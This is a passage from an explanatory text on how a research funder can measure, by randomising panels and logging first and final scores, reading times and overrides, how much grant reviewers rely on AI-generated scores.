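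It is cheaper to compare each panel with itself. All reviewers record a first score, and then only some panels see the AI scores. The funder works out who would have won on the first scores and who wins on the final ones. Panels change their minds for other reasons, so it subtracts the changes in the panels that saw no AI scores. An invented competition might produce these results:

| | AI scores shown | AI scores withheld |
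|---|---|---|
| Applications | 200 | 200 |
| Awards | 40 | 40 |
| Awards that would have gone elsewhere on first scores | 9 | 4 |

The AI scores appear to have redirected about five of the 40 awards, but a gap between 9 and 4 could easily be chance. Even if every award counted as an independent observation, the funder would need about 130 awards in each group, or more than three such competitions, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size. Each group should have its own share of the budget, so that nobody loses a grant because the AI raised scores in the other group.

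Changes in scores are easier to detect than changes in awards, and the funder can measure them even if reviewers see the AI score from the start. It calculates how much reviewers' final scores rise, on average, for each extra point in the AI score. This slope will usually be above zero even when the AI score is hidden, because people and the model respond to some of the same strengths. If both use the same scale, the average weight on the AI score is

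w = (slope when shown − slope when withheld) ÷ (1 − slope when withheld)

If the slope is 0.2 when the score is hidden and 0.44 when it is visible, w is 0.24 ÷ 0.8, or 0.3. This w is an average that includes people like Reviewer B, who have no individual w.

The funder should randomise whole panels, since a reviewer who has seen the AI score may mention it in the discussion. If the funder switches the score on and off between applications, a reviewer who has used the AI on ten applications may read the eleventh differently even when its score is hidden. Wang and Baiocchi show that this design gives biased results when people's habits change with use. They propose a design in which some people always have the algorithm's help, some never do, and others start or stop at different times.

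If reviewers who stop using the AI judge applications worse than colleagues who never had it, they may have lost some of the skill they need to oversee it. Wang and Baiocchi call this the skilling effect. A funder could look for it by checking whether these reviewers still catch planted errors.

### Reading time and the authority to disagree

A randomised test shows how much a group of reviewers relies on the AI score, but not whether a person considered a particular application, which the ICO asks for in its draft guidance. Checking this requires records of individual reviews. The most useful records are the reviewer's first and final scores and the time they first saw the AI output.

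Reading time can show that a reviewer did not read all of an application. A reviewer who had a 4,000-word proposal open for three minutes can't have read it all. An hour is much weaker evidence that she read it, because she may have left the page open while doing something else. If reviewers know that the funder judges them by reading time, more of them will probably leave pages open.

These records are more useful when the funder compares reviewers who see the AI output with reviewers who don't. If 70% of reviewers open the annexes when the AI output is hidden but only 40% do when it is visible, that suggests automation bias, regardless of how the scores change. If both groups open the annexes equally often but scores still move towards the AI's when reviewers can see them, anchoring is a more likely explanation.

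Reviewers also need real authority to disagree with the model, and a funder can check this by following each override to the final decision. If reviewers overrule the model on 30 applications and a programme manager reverses 27 of those decisions, the reviewers have little real authority. A form that lets reviewers agree with one click but requires a written justification for an override also gives a tired reviewer a reason to agree. The funder could ask for the same short explanation either way, including the page of the application that supports it. Reviewer B would then have to say where he had looked in order to agree that the leak sensor has no field data.
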